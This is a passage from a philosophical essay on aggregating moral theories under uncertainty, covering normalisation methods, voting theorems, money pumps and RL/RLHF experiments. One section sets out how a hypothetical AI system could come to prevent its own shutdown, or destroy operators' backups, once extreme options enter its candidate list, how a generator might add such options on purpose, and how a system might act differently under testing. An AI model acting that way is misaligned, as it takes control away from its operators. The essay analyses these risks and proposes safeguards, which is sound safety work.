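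If the theories do have a common unit, the impossibility disappears. Roberts reports a theorem by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers that any method meeting the conditions ranks options by a weighted sum whenever the sums differ. The theorem allows unequal weights but doesn't show that they should be credences. One reason to use credences is that splitting a theory into exact copies then leaves its total weight unchanged.

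Another method compares levels instead of units. Suppose every theory grades each option as excellent, acceptable, wrong or terrible. The method could then rank options by their median grade, weighted by credence. With three or any larger odd number of equally credible theories, this satisfies Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. But a theory with more than half the credence always determines the median, so T₁ would be a dictator in the official's case. Each grade must also mean the same thing in every theory. If one theory grades an act as terrible and another grades an equally bad act as wrong, a similar impossibility result applies again.

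These results let us test the claim, made without proof in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, that no normalisation that respects Pareto and has no dictator is independent of irrelevant alternatives or immune to lying. The independence part is correct for the pairwise condition if there are at least three options, the theories can assign them any values, and changing a theory's arbitrary unit never changes the verdict, because Sen's theorem then applies. This holds even if each theory's scale also depends on the other theories.

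The claim is false without the requirement about units. The simplest procedure leaves every theory's numbers as they are and adds them up, weighted by credence. This procedure respects Pareto and pairwise independence and has no dictator. The claim is also false for Contraction Consistency, which every broad normalisation satisfies as long as each theory values an option the same way on every menu.

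### What each surrender costs

The official might want three things from a method. Her ranking of the flats and the reserve should depend only on those two options. Each theory should have influence in proportion to its credence, which would prevent fanaticism. And she should not have to compare units across theories. The second aim, equal say, is stronger than non-dictatorship, so the trade-off among the three aims is less precise than the theorems, but the site example shows what she loses by giving up each one.

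| What she gives up | Method | Choice with the landfill | Choice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of other options | Narrow range | Reserve | Flats |
| Equal say | My Favourite Theory | Flats | Flats |
| Avoiding comparisons of units | One-to-one exchange rate | Reserve | Reserve |

If she gives up independence, the landfill company can change the outcome by bidding or withdrawing, even though nobody wants a landfill.

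If she gives up equal say by following My Favourite Theory, she will build the flats however small their advantage on T₁ and however large the reserve's advantage on T₂. Barry and Tomlin describe a starker case in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility* (2016). Sue is 51% confident that abortion is permissible, but she accepts that if it isn't, it is a serious wrong, akin to murder. She is sure that she may continue the pregnancy. My Favourite Theory permits the abortion, which Barry and Tomlin find highly implausible because people don't ordinarily accept a 49% chance of doing something so wrong.

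With a one-to-one exchange rate, the reserve wins by 7.8 to 5.5, with or without the landfill. The official must then defend the rate, because the flats win if a unit on T₂ is worth less than about 0.49 units on T₁. Fanaticism can also return. If her credence in T₂ were only 0.001 but the reserve were worth 10,000 on that theory, T₂ would contribute 10 to the case for the reserve, while T₁ would contribute about 4 to the case for the flats.

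*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives an extreme example. Someone has 0.0001% credence in a view on which she may not lie unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The rest of her credence is in utilitarianism. On the natural assumption that both views place the same value on a life, her credence in the first view counts for as much as 10⁹⁴ lives, so she may not lie even to save everyone on Earth. A different exchange rate between the views could reduce the first view's influence. But if a theory sets no limit on the stakes, any fixed rate leaves some possible decision in which a tiny credence in that theory determines the choice.

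Nash bargaining with a fixed disagreement point needs no common unit, has no dictator and ignores unchosen options. But it violates the pairwise condition, because its ranking of two options depends on the disagreement point's value on each theory. If leaving the site alone is worth 0 on both theories, the reserve ranks above the flats, which gain nothing on T₂. If it is instead worth 5 on T₁, because people walk their dogs there, and −10 on T₂, because the site leaks chemicals into a stream, the flats rank higher, by 6.83 to 3.85. Yet the values of the flats and the reserve haven't changed on either theory. Broad normalisation depends on its reference set in a similar way.

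### False reports

The other part of the claim in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* is about lying. A method is open to lying if replacing a theory's true values with false ones can lead to an outcome that is better by the true values. The people who explain a theory to an agent can misreport its values in this way.

This part follows from a theorem that Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. If a method always selects one option without using chance, at least three options can win, and voters may have any preferences, then either the method has a dictator or a voter can sometimes get a better result by giving a false report. Gibbard's version covers ballots of any kind, including numerical scores.

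Suppose all three uses of the site are available and an adviser wants the best outcome on T₁. Under narrow range normalisation, she can report that the reserve is worth 0 on T₁ instead of 6. The flats then beat the reserve by 0.55 to 0.45, and the outcome improves from 6 to 10 on T₁'s true values. A fixed exchange rate doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation. The adviser can report that the flats are worth 20, which raises their score to 11, above the reserve's 7.8. A common unit therefore solves the problem of independence but not the problem of lying. (With only two options, narrow normalisation is immune to exaggeration because it uses only the direction of each theory's preference.)

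The post mentions one partial defence. Owen Cotton-Barratt showed that variance normalisation resists strategic distortion in certain circumstances, if whoever reports one theory's values doesn't know the others. The post's author admits to not fully understanding this result, which would in any case give little protection against an adviser who knows the agent's other theories.

Using chance makes complete immunity possible. In 1977, Gibbard considered rules that turn strict rankings of at least three options into a lottery over those options. He required that an option have no chance of winning if everyone prefers some other option. The only such rules that never reward a false ranking select a voter at random, with fixed probabilities, and choose that voter's favourite. Aanund Hylland extended the result to numerical utilities in 1980, again requiring that the rule respect unanimous preferences.

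The fixed probabilities can match the agent's credences instead of being equal, as in the credence-weighted lottery. An adviser who misreports T₁'s favourite can then only make the outcome worse by T₁'s true values. The drawback is that the official's lottery gives the flats a 55% chance, even though their advantage over the reserve within T₁'s range is much smaller than the reserve's advantage over them within T₂'s. An adviser can also still manipulate her by lying about how credible a theory is.

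### Withdrawing an option

An honest adviser may still choose which options to propose. *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 1998) studies elections in which candidates decide whether to stand. Its theorem covers procedures that choose one winner from at least three potential candidates, using only the voters' strict rankings of those who stand. The procedure must elect any candidate whom every voter ranks first among those standing. Under any such procedure without a dictator, there is some set of rankings for which a losing candidate can change the winner by leaving a race in which every potential candidate is standing.

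Their example has three voters, who rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. A majority vote between a and b decides who faces c. Candidate a would lose to c in the final, but b would beat c. The first voter prefers b to c, so she votes for b in the first round, and b wins overall. If c withdraws, a beats b by two votes to one, so c has a reason to withdraw if c prefers a to b.

Suppose each option has a sponsor who wants that option most and doesn't vote. Dutta and colleagues show that if there is no dictator, the sponsor of a losing option would in some cases prefer the result of withdrawing it. This result doesn't assume that the procedure's choices fit a single ranking, so it isn't simply Arrow's theorem applied to elections. It also doesn't assume that voters have equal weight.

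The theorem covers the Borda rule with a tie-breaking rule, but it doesn't directly cover methods that use the sizes of gaps between options. However, when a menu has three options and each theory's middle option lies exactly halfway between its best and worst, narrow range and variance normalisation both give the same verdicts as the Borda rule. They must then also allow strategic withdrawal, unless one theory has so much credence that its favourite always wins. The theorem doesn't show how often such opportunities arise.

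### Computational resistance

Another hope is that manipulation will be possible but too difficult to plan. Menton examines 22 forms of electoral control, which include adding or removing candidates or voters and holding preliminary rounds. A voting system is immune to a form of control if that control can never change the result. If the control can sometimes change the result, the system is vulnerable if there is an efficient method for finding out when, and resistant if finding out is NP-hard.

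Normalised range voting is resistant to 20 of the 22 forms of control and vulnerable to the other two, adding voters and removing voters to prevent a particular candidate from winning. Plain range voting is resistant to only four forms but immune to nine, whereas normalised range voting is immune to none. Stretching each voter's scores therefore makes control harder to plan in many cases, but it also allows some forms of control that are impossible under plain range voting.

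NP-hardness describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with the size of the problem, and many actual cases may be easy. A consultant with 20 spare proposals has about a million combinations to choose from when adding options. If the agent has only a few theories, a computer can check every combination quickly. Adding voters is one of the two vulnerable cases, and its closest moral equivalent is persuading the agent to take new theories seriously.

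### The purpose of the scale

Whether a method should resist changes to the menu depends partly on what the scale is for. It might be meant to describe how theories really compare, to limit the influence of theories with very high stakes, or to provide a workable unit for theories that can't be compared.

If the scale is meant to describe a real relation between theories, menu dependence is very hard to defend. A company's decision to bid for a landfill doesn't affect how much human welfare matters compared with ecosystems.

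An agent who wants to limit the influence of high stakes has slightly more leeway. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares this to limiting the influence of a person with extraordinarily strong preferences. But she could set that limit in advance, and would need a reason to change it whenever someone made a new proposal.

Menu dependence is easiest to defend as part of a fair settlement between incomparable theories. If there is no true exchange rate between them, choosing the reserve from one list and the flats from another doesn't misrepresent anything. A committee can reasonably reach different compromises when it has different proposals. When the list includes the landfill, the official can see that the reserve keeps most of what T₁ values in the flats, which is a reason to regard choosing the reserve as a modest concession. The narrow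 method treats the same choice as a complete defeat for T₁ if the landfill is removed.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie makes a related criticism of the pairwise condition. It seems right that a comparison of Al Gore and George W. Bush in the 2000 American election should ignore what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But the condition also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and was not irrelevant in the ordinary sense.

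The idea of a settlement supports menu dependence less well when someone with an interest in the result writes the list. If the landfill is a genuine proposal for the site, the official can treat it as part of the situation to be settled. If an opponent of the flats invited the bid to weaken T₁, it is hard to see why the tactic should succeed under a fair settlement. Narrow normalisation gives the same result in both cases.

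### When a new option matters

Some moral theories themselves make an act's value depend on the alternatives. Suppose a woman outside a burning building can stay out or rescue one child at serious risk to herself. She has credence 0.6 in a theory of rescue, on which staying out is worth 0 and rescuing the child is worth 10. She has credence 0.4 in a theory that gives great weight to her own safety and reverses those values. If the two theories' units are exchanged at a fixed rate of one to one, rescuing the child has an expected value of 6 and staying out has an expected value of 4.

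She then sees that she could save a second child at no extra risk. On the theory of rescue, saving both is worth 20, but saving only one is now worth −20, because she would be leaving the other to die for no reason. On the theory about safety, saving both is worth 0. Overall, saving both scores 12, staying out still scores 4, and saving only one falls to −12. Staying out now ranks above saving only one, although the exchange rate hasn't changed. The pairwise condition allows this because the value of saving only one child has changed on the theory of rescue.

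Barry and Tomlin go further and argue that a morally uncertain agent should evaluate sets of options instead of individual options. They ask which options she may choose from, which can differ from which option is best. They think that evaluating options one at a time misses concerns central to non-consequentialist theories, but they acknowledge that their approach makes it harder to compare theories.

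A new option can also carry information. Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to take a job when the company offers her a bonus for denying that she has seen a safety report. She would never accept the bonus, but the offer suggests that the company is hiding something, and this makes the job worse on each of her theories.

We can distinguish this from a change of scale by withdrawing the new option. The engineer still has a reason to distrust the company if it withdraws the bonus. When the landfill company withdraws its bid, the official's verdict reverses, although she has learned nothing new about the flats or the reserve.

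### A money pump

Menu dependence can also make an agent pay for nothing. Suppose the official follows narrow range normalisation and chooses the reserve when all three options are available. The landfill company then withdraws, and a broker offers to switch her plan from the reserve to the flats for a small fee. With only two options left, the flats win by 0.55 to 0.45, so she pays. The landfill company bids again, and the broker offers to restore the reserve for a second fee. With three options available, the reserve is ahead again, so she pays. She has the reserve, as she did at the start, but has paid two fees, which makes her worse off on both theories.

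A defender can reply that the official should regulate her own choices, for instance by refusing any option that is worse on every theory than one she has already turned down. After the first trade, she would refuse to buy back the reserve, because she could have kept it without paying either fee. If she had foreseen both offers, she could also have refused the first and kept the reserve.

Self-regulation prevents the loss in this case, but the official then no longer follows the narrow rule. When the broker offers to restore the reserve, the rule requires her to accept, but she refuses because of what she did earlier. A colleague with the same credences and the same three options, but no history of trades, would choose the reserve. If the official doesn't foresee the second offer, she still pays one fee and ends up with the flats, so the landfill company has changed her choice by withdrawing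 its bid at the right moment.

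## What can an agent do to its own verdicts by shaping its future options?

The official who paid for nothing faced a broker who profited each time the landfill company changed its mind. An agent who rescales at every choice can also follow a bad plan when nobody else is involved.

### A plan that is worse on every theory

The case that turned Gustafsson against My Favourite Theory also works against narrow normalisation. The agent there was evenly divided between T₁ and T₂ and about to read an argument that would favour one of them. Going up would then be worth 5 on the supported theory and 1 on the other, and going down 4 on both. With only two options, narrow normalisation also sides with the more credible theory, so she goes up whatever she learns. If the argument raises her credence in the supported theory by ε, that plan has an expected value on each theory of

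(1/2 + ε) × 5 + (1/2 − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε,

which is less than the 4 she would get by always going down, as long as ε is less than 1/4.

Her plan violates plan dominance, the principle that an agent should not follow a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value on every theory in which she has some credence. MacAskill and colleagues could answer several objections to narrow normalisation by denying that theories are comparable, but not this one, because plan dominance only compares plans within each theory.

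Someone might object that the truth of T₁ has no bearing on which argument gets published, so the chance should stay at 1/2 whichever theory is true. Gustafsson replies that plan dominance would then rule out maximising expected value even when theories share a unit. Suppose two theories share a unit and the argument will raise the agent's credence in one of them to 3/4. Going up will be worth 5 on the supported theory and 1 on the other, while going down will be worth 2 and 6 respectively. After reading the argument, she should go up, because the expected value of going up is 4 and that of going down is 3. But if each theory gives the argument an even chance of supporting it, always going up is worth 3 on both theories and always going down is worth 4.

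In another of Gustafsson's cases, a separate random event sets the stakes. This avoids a feature that may also seem odd, that the stakes depend on which argument the agent reads. Going down is always worth 6 on both theories. Going up is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the random event determines which theory gives the 7. If she rescales, she goes up whenever the 7 falls on the theory she now finds more credible. That plan has an expected value of 5 + 3ε on each theory, which is less than 6 if ε is below 1/3.

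Lockhart's principle had faced a similar objection. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, argued that treating theories equally is implausible when they have different amounts at stake in a situation. Sepielli later added that the principle can lead to a course of action that another course dominates.

The two complaints are connected, even without any learning. Suppose an agent has credence 1/3 in each of three theories and receives three proposals in turn. Compared with refusing, accepting a proposal is better by 1 on two theories and worse by 3 on the other, which is a different theory each time. Under narrow normalisation, the agent accepts every proposal by 2/3 to 1/3. If each theory's values add up across the proposals, accepting all three totals 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 on every theory, so she would have done better on all of them by refusing everything.

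### Normalising over plans

One repair is to compute the scale over all the plans available at the start, instead of over the options at each choice. The first case, with ε = 0.05, has four plans.

| Plan | Expected value on T₁ | Expected value on T₂ | Range-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0.29 |
| Up only if the argument supports T₁ | 4.55 | 2.65 | 0.50 |
| Up only if the argument supports T₂ | 2.65 | 4.55 | 0.50 |
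| Always down | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.71 |

(The scores set each theory's worst plan to 0 and its best to 1.) Always going down now wins, as plan dominance requires.

The drawback is that the agent's choice can depend on options she no longer has. Suppose that, if the argument had supported T₂, she could also have committed an atrocity worth 4 on T₁ and −100 on T₂. T₂'s range over the plans rises from 1.9 to 59.1, while T₁'s stays at 1.9. The argument turns out to support T₁, so she cannot commit the atrocity. Yet she should now go up instead of down, because T₂ has lost most of its weight.

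This violates decision-tree separability, the principle that what an agent should choose now does not depend on options she can no longer reach. Gustafsson also sees no reason to give the start of the tree special status in later choices. If the agent moved the starting point forward with each choice, she would again be rescaling at every choice.

He argues that the dilemma is general. Suppose an agent refuses to compare units across theories and faces only a choice between going up, which the two theories value at 5 and 1, and going down, which both value at 4. She can say only that the theories disagree and that one is slightly more credible, so it is hard to see what she could do except follow that one. If decision-tree separability holds, she must do the same when the choice is one branch of a larger tree, and she ends up with the dominated plan.

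Maximising expected choiceworthiness with a constant exchange rate satisfies both principles, even if the rate is arbitrary. Gustafsson concludes that it might therefore still be the best approach. An agent who revises her rate along the way loses this protection, because it comes from using the same rate throughout.

### A shield against moral learning

An agent who rescales can also change how she will respond to future evidence. This constructed example uses the theories and values from the case of the promise and the secret. An agent has credence 0.4 in T₁, the theory about loyalty, and 0.6 in T₂, the theory about doing good. Next month she must choose between keeping a promise to a friend (A) and helping a stranger (B), and she expects to learn more about which theory is right before she chooses.

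Another friend offers to tell her a secret. If she hears it, she will also be able to reveal it next month (D).

| Option | T₁ | T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A: keep the promise | 10 | 0 |
| B: help the stranger | 0 | 10 |
| D: reveal the secret | −90 | 5 |

Let p be her credence in T₁ next month. Without D, both ranges are 10, so A wins under narrow range normalisation if p is greater than 1/2. With D, T₁'s range is 100, so A scores p/10 and B scores 1 − p. A then wins only if p is greater than 10/11, or about 0.91. Under variance normalisation, the threshold is about 0.92.

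At her present credences, B wins with or without D, but hearing the secret protects this verdict from what she might learn. Suppose there is a 1/3 chance that her credence in T₁ will rise to 0.8 and a 2/3 chance that it will fall to 0.2. Without D, she will keep the promise in the first case and help the stranger in the second. With D, she will help the stranger in both.

She can study the arguments fairly, hold no false beliefs, become 80% confident that loyalty matters most, and still break the promise because she is able to betray a confidence. An option that was terrible on T₂ instead of T₁ would have the opposite effect. If it were worth 5 on T₁ and −90 on T₂, she would keep the promise whenever her credence in T₁ was above 1/11.

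Plan dominance does not forbid her from hearing the secret. Without the secret, if T₁ is true, she has a (1/3 × 0.8)/0.4 = 2/3 chance of coming to favour it, so her plan is worth 6.67 on T₁. If T₂ is true, she has an 8/9 chance of coming to favour it, so her plan is worth 8.89 on T₂. With the secret, she always helps the stranger, which is worth 0 on T₁ and 10 on T₂. Hearing the secret is therefore better on T₂, because it removes the risk that misleading evidence will lead her away from the right act. But at an exchange rate of one to one, it lowers the expected choiceworthiness of her plan from 8 to 6.

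### Choosing the menu by the same rule

An agent who uses her method for moral uncertainty to decide whether to hear the secret will still favour the shield if that method is narrow range normalisation. She has two options, so each theory's gap between them is scaled to 1, and hearing the secret wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The calculation leaves out that T₁'s loss of 6.67 is the whole value of her plan on that theory, while T₂'s gain of 1.11 is a small improvement.

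A third option can reverse this result. Suppose she could instead bind herself now to keep the promise whatever she learns, and this option is worth 10 on T₁ and 0 on T₂.

| Choice now | T₁ | T₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the secret | 0 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Decline to hear it | 6.67 | 8.89 | 0.80 |
| Bind herself to keep the promise | 10 | 0 | 0.40 |

Declining now wins, so whether she raises the shield next month depends on whether she thinks of a commitment she will reject. To decide whether that commitment belongs on the list, she would need to make another choice with its own list, and the same question would arise there. If she rescales at every level, the regress never reaches a list justified on other grounds.

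She could try to end the regress by normalising over all her plans at once. One plan is to hear the secret and reveal it, which is worth −90 on T₁, so T₁'s range over the plans is 100 and T₂'s is 10. Always helping the stranger then scores 0.60, while declining the secret and acting on what she learns scores 0.56. She no longer gains anything by hearing the secret, but only because D already has its full effect on the normalisation whether or not she hears it. Even if she declines and her credence in T₁ then rises to 0.8, she should still break the promise, because hearing and revealing the secret was one of her original plans.

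An exchange rate chosen on other grounds ends the regress. If both theories' units are fixed at one to one, hearing the secret doesn't affect her later choice between A and B, so she can base her decision about hearing it on ordinary reasons, such as whether her friend needs someone to talk to.

### Systems that propose their own options

Some AI systems list candidate actions, score each one and carry out the highest scorer. If such a system scored actions on several moral theories and normalised the scores over its candidates, whatever produced the list would partly determine the exchange rate between the theories. This section uses constructed numbers to argue how such a system could behave. Experiments have addressed a different question. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) tested algorithms for balancing goals on incomparable scales in sequential versions of moral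 dilemmas.

The effect could influence whether people can switch a system off. Suppose a system has credence 0.6 in T₁, under which it should defer to its operators, and 0.4 in T₂, under which it should do as much good as possible. Option A is now accepting a shutdown, B is preventing it, and D is destroying the operators' backups. With the same values as before, the system accepts the shutdown if its only options are A and B, but prevents it if D is also available.

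Some formal work on shutdown assumes that this can't happen. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It says that, under certain conditions, many agents would favour preventing shutdown because they think they can do more good if they keep running. Two of those conditions are transitivity and menu-independence, which means that an agent that weakly prefers X to Y on one menu does so on every menu containing both. Narrow normalisation violates both conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply to a system that uses it. That isn't reassuring, because the system's attitude to shutdown can change with its list of candidates.

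In the most worrying case, an option like D gets onto the list because the system understands how its scale works and proposes D to weaken T₁. One part of the system may write the list while another scores it, and the part that writes it is then in the same position as the consultant who drafted a committee's options.

The prospect of moral learning can give such a system the motive it needs. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines a corrigible goal as one that would give the agent the same best actions even if its developer's updates were guaranteed never to change it. A similar test applies to the agent who could hear a secret. If her credences were never going to change, she would help the stranger either way, and hearing the secret would tie with declining it. Because her credences may change, the narrow rule favours hearing it. She fails the test because her best action depends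 on whether her credences can change.

The paper proposes a way to transform a goal so that an agent has no incentive to preserve it. If that worked for moral credences, it would remove this motive, but a system without it could still produce options like D.

Training could have the same effect on a generator that represents nothing about moral theories. Suppose the system above includes an option like D on 10% of its lists, and chooses B on those lists and A on the others. Suppose also that training rewards B, perhaps because B completes more tasks. If each round of training doubles the odds of a list that leads to B, about 78% of lists will include such an option after five rounds and more than 99% after ten. The system never carries out D, so penalising only harmful actions would not make the generator propose it less often. A different reward could just as easily select for lists that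 weaken T₂.

The options may also appear by accident. Suppose a generator proposes A and B along with some random extras, and each extra has a 2% chance of being like D. The chance that the list contains at least one such option is about 10% with 5 extras and about 64% with 50. Giving the system more time to think of alternatives could therefore make it much more likely to prevent its own shutdown, even though it hasn't learned anything about A or B.

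To tell these explanations apart, testers could compare how often options like D appear when they would change the verdict and when they wouldn't. If the cause is accidental, the two rates should be about the same. If they differ, the testers could switch to a fixed exchange rate and tell the system. A generator that was deliberately exploiting the scale would have no further reason to propose D, while a habit produced by training would probably persist until further training removed it. (A system that knew about the test might behave differently during it.)

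### Fixing the scale before generating options

The most direct safeguard is for the designers to choose each theory's spread before the system proposes anything. Adding options later, deliberately or accidentally, then cannot reverse the order of A and B. In the secret example, the threshold stays at 1/2 whether or not the agent can reveal the secret, so the shield fails too.

The designers still have to defend the scale they chose and keep it separate from the system's output. If they update it every year using a record of the options the system has considered, a generator could raise the share of betrayals in that record by proposing a few extreme options each day. Even a small rise can reverse a verdict, as in the case of the job with confidential records, and it would affect every decision made on the new scale.

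A fixed scale also can't help if the generator leaves an option out. If the generator never proposes accepting the shutdown, the system must choose between B and D, and B wins. Leaving an option out is simpler than adding D, and it works under every aggregation method in this debate because no method can select an option that isn't on the list.

### A reference set the agent can't edit

The designers could instead lock the reference set and let the system recompute the scale as its understanding of each theory improves. This stops the system from changing the scale by proposing new options. But the scale also depends on the value each theory assigns to the listed options, which the system may estimate itself. If it exaggerates how bad a listed betrayal is on T₁, it weakens T₁ without changing the list. To prevent this, the designers would have to lock those values too, but then the system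 could no longer correct honest mistakes in them.

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested a reference distribution that nobody would have to write by hand. For methods that use a mean or variance, the agent would pick a theory at random and take the policy it ranks highest, instead of picking any policy at random. In the case of the secret, the reference set would contain only A and B, and the threshold would stay at 1/2. But if revealing the secret were worth 11 on T₂ instead of 5, T₂ would rank D highest, and D would replace B in the reference set. The threshold would rise to about 0.90, even though B would still beat D at the agent's present credences. The suggested distribution therefore excludes options that no theory ranks highest, but it can still include an option that is slightly better than B on T₂ and terrible on T₁.

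### Separating generation from scoring

The generator can reverse a verdict without access to the system's credences or scores, though it needs them to design an option that only just does so. It only has to identify what T₁ condemns, since an option worth −90 on T₁ is enough to make B win at any credence in T₁ up to 10/11.

A result about committees also suggests that ignorance gives limited protection against manipulation. *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) studies a self-interested chair who decides the order in which a committee votes on pairs of alternatives. It shows that a chair who knows nothing about how members will vote can do as well as one who knows everything. She can do so by using insertion sort, which in its general form takes items one at a time and places each among those already ranked. The chair controls the order of votes, not which alternatives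 are on the list, so the result bears most directly on a system that compares candidates two at a time. Narrow normalisation can produce cycles in such comparisons, which gives whoever sets the order more influence.

Separation doesn't stop accidents, and it stops selection by training only if the generator's training doesn't depend on the action the system finally takes. If the designers reward both parts for the same successful outcome, the generator learns which lists lead to reward without ever seeing a score.

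### Rerunning the choice with options removed

Testers can also delete each rejected option in turn and repeat the calculation. If the system prevents its shutdown when D is on the list but accepts shutdown when D is removed, they know that including D changed the result, regardless of how D got on the list.

Two options like D would defeat this test. If both are worth −90 on T₁ and 5 on T₂, removing either one leaves T₁'s range at 100, so the verdict stays the same. The testers would have to remove both together. With 20 candidates, there are more than 500,000 ways to remove options while keeping the winner. Under the range rule, though, testers could concentrate on the options with extreme values.

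The test can also miss the shield if the testers remove options without varying the agent's credences. When her credence in T₁ is 0.4, B wins with or without D, so removing D makes it seem harmless. At 0.8, however, A wins without D and B wins with it. The testers should therefore look for the credence at which the verdict changes and check whether removing options shifts that threshold.

The testers can't tell from a changed verdict which answer is right. When the landfill company withdrew its bid, the official switched from the nature reserve to the flats, although the reserve may have been the better compromise. Deleting options also doesn't help the testers find any that the generator left out. For that, they need a second source of options, and under narrow normalisation those options would change the scale again.

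*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* raises a related concern about systems that modify themselves.

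## What happens in learning systems that rescale several objectives?

The system that prevented its own shutdown was hypothetical. The nearest real experiments used small simulated agents that weighed two moral theories against each other. Much larger systems, including chatbots, use similar arithmetic to combine people's preferences or several measures of an answer's quality. These systems provide evidence about how the arithmetic behaves, but their developers didn't build them to aggregate moral theories.

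### Trolley problems on a grid

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman used reinforcement learning to train agents, which learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem. A trolley runs towards X people, where X varies from 1 to 10, and the agent can stand on a switch to divert it towards one bystander. Under utilitarianism all harm to people counts, whereas under deontology only the harm the agent causes counts.

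Each agent used one of two methods. Under variance voting, the agent divides each theory's values by the square root of their average variance over the situations the agent encounters. In Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network and a budget of votes for or against actions. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. Nash voting is named after Nash equilibrium and is different from Nash bargaining.

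One grid also included a "doomsday" action.

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Use the switch | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Trigger doomsday | −300 | −10 |

No agent triggered doomsday, but when that option was available, agents using variance voting did nothing in many cases where they would otherwise have used the switch.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the agent makes a single choice, and X is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 10. Without doomsday, the spread is about 2.6 on utilitarianism and 0.5 on deontology. With ten people on the track, the agent uses the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 37%. Doomsday multiplies utilitarianism's spread by about 54 and deontology's by only 9, which raises the threshold to about 78%. (The trained agents took many small steps, so their thresholds were different.)

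Deleting dominated options would remove doomsday here, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that it would return if the agent had even a small credence in a third theory that favoured it.

Doomsday had no effect under Nash voting, but that method had other faults. In a single trolley problem, the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. When the agent could also push a large man in front of the trolley, Nash voting never chose the switch as a compromise, though variance voting did at similar credences. Ecoffet and Lehman also raise the possibility, which they didn't test, that a theory's network might steer the agent into situations with high stakes for a rival theory so that the rival uses up its votes.

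Splitting a theory into several versions can change the result of a vote, depending on how the voting budgets are set. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of a theory's budget, and each theory's budget equals its credence. With 40% credence, deontology's vote can be as large as √0.4, or about 0.63, and utilitarianism wins with √0.6, or about 0.77. If the designer divides deontology into two versions with 20% each, their combined vote can reach 2 × √0.2, or about 0.89, and deontology wins. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence.

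Variance voting can also fail to reach a decision, because the agent's behaviour affects how the theories are scaled. In one of their examples, an agent with equal credence in two theories comes to a fork where T₁ favours going right by 100 and T₂ favours going left by 100. Going left leads to another choice, where the gap between the options is 4 on T₁ and 20 on T₂. If the agent usually goes left, T₂'s average variance is 1,300 and T₁'s is 1,252. T₂ then has slightly less weight, so the method favours going right. The path on the right has the opposite effect, so an agent that usually goes right should go left. An agent that always takes the action with the highest score would keep switching between left and right.

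These experiments were small, with one training run per variant. The designers wrote the options and their values, so the agents could not invent an option like doomsday.

### Reward models as a Borda count

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people two answers to a question, ask which is better, and fit a reward model that gives every answer a score. If answers a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the usual model sets the probability that someone chooses a at

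P(a over b) = eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾).

The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

When people have different values, a single score has to combine them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as a Borda count, which here means an answer's average chance of being chosen over the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn evenly from the list, and a model that can give any answer any score.

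The ranking therefore depends on which answers are on the list, as it did when adding B′, a slightly worse version of B, put B ahead of A. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to a detailed one, and the developers add a copy of the detailed answer that contains a typing error. Everyone ranks this copy just below the original. The short answer still wins 60% of its comparisons, but the original detailed answer now wins an average of 70% of its comparisons and gets the highest score.

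*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a reversal of this kind in systems trained on synthetic preferences. With two alternatives, the system almost always chose the one that the majority preferred. After a third was added to the data, it almost always chose the other original alternative. A rival method kept choosing the majority's favourite. It is based on maximal lotteries, which no other lottery beats by majority preference on average. But its results can also change with the options available. If equal majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it gives each a one-third chance, and removing C makes A certain to win.

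A Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. Each higher option was worth twice its number to half of the people and nothing to the rest. Option 0.9 was worth 0.9 on average, but its Borda count was the same as option 0.4's. The fitted scores followed the Borda count closely. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

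The same problem arises when developers pool comparisons made for different purposes. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, half the comparisons judged which answer was more helpful and half judged which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for one trained on both. They reduced the 25.1% to 13.4% by fitting a range of scores to each answer and judging it by the bottom of that range. The experiment shows that pooling objectives can have serious effects, but it did not vary the list of answers.

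The theorem fits real chatbots only loosely. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an election has a fixed set of separate candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of related answers. It also notes that the model changes as developers collect data.

### More than two answers at a time

Developers can also ask people to choose from longer lists, but this causes a different problem. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trace it to the usual model's assumption that the ratio between the chances of choosing two answers stays the same whatever else is on the list. They call this assumption independence of irrelevant alternatives too, although here the term describes people's choices instead of a method of aggregation.

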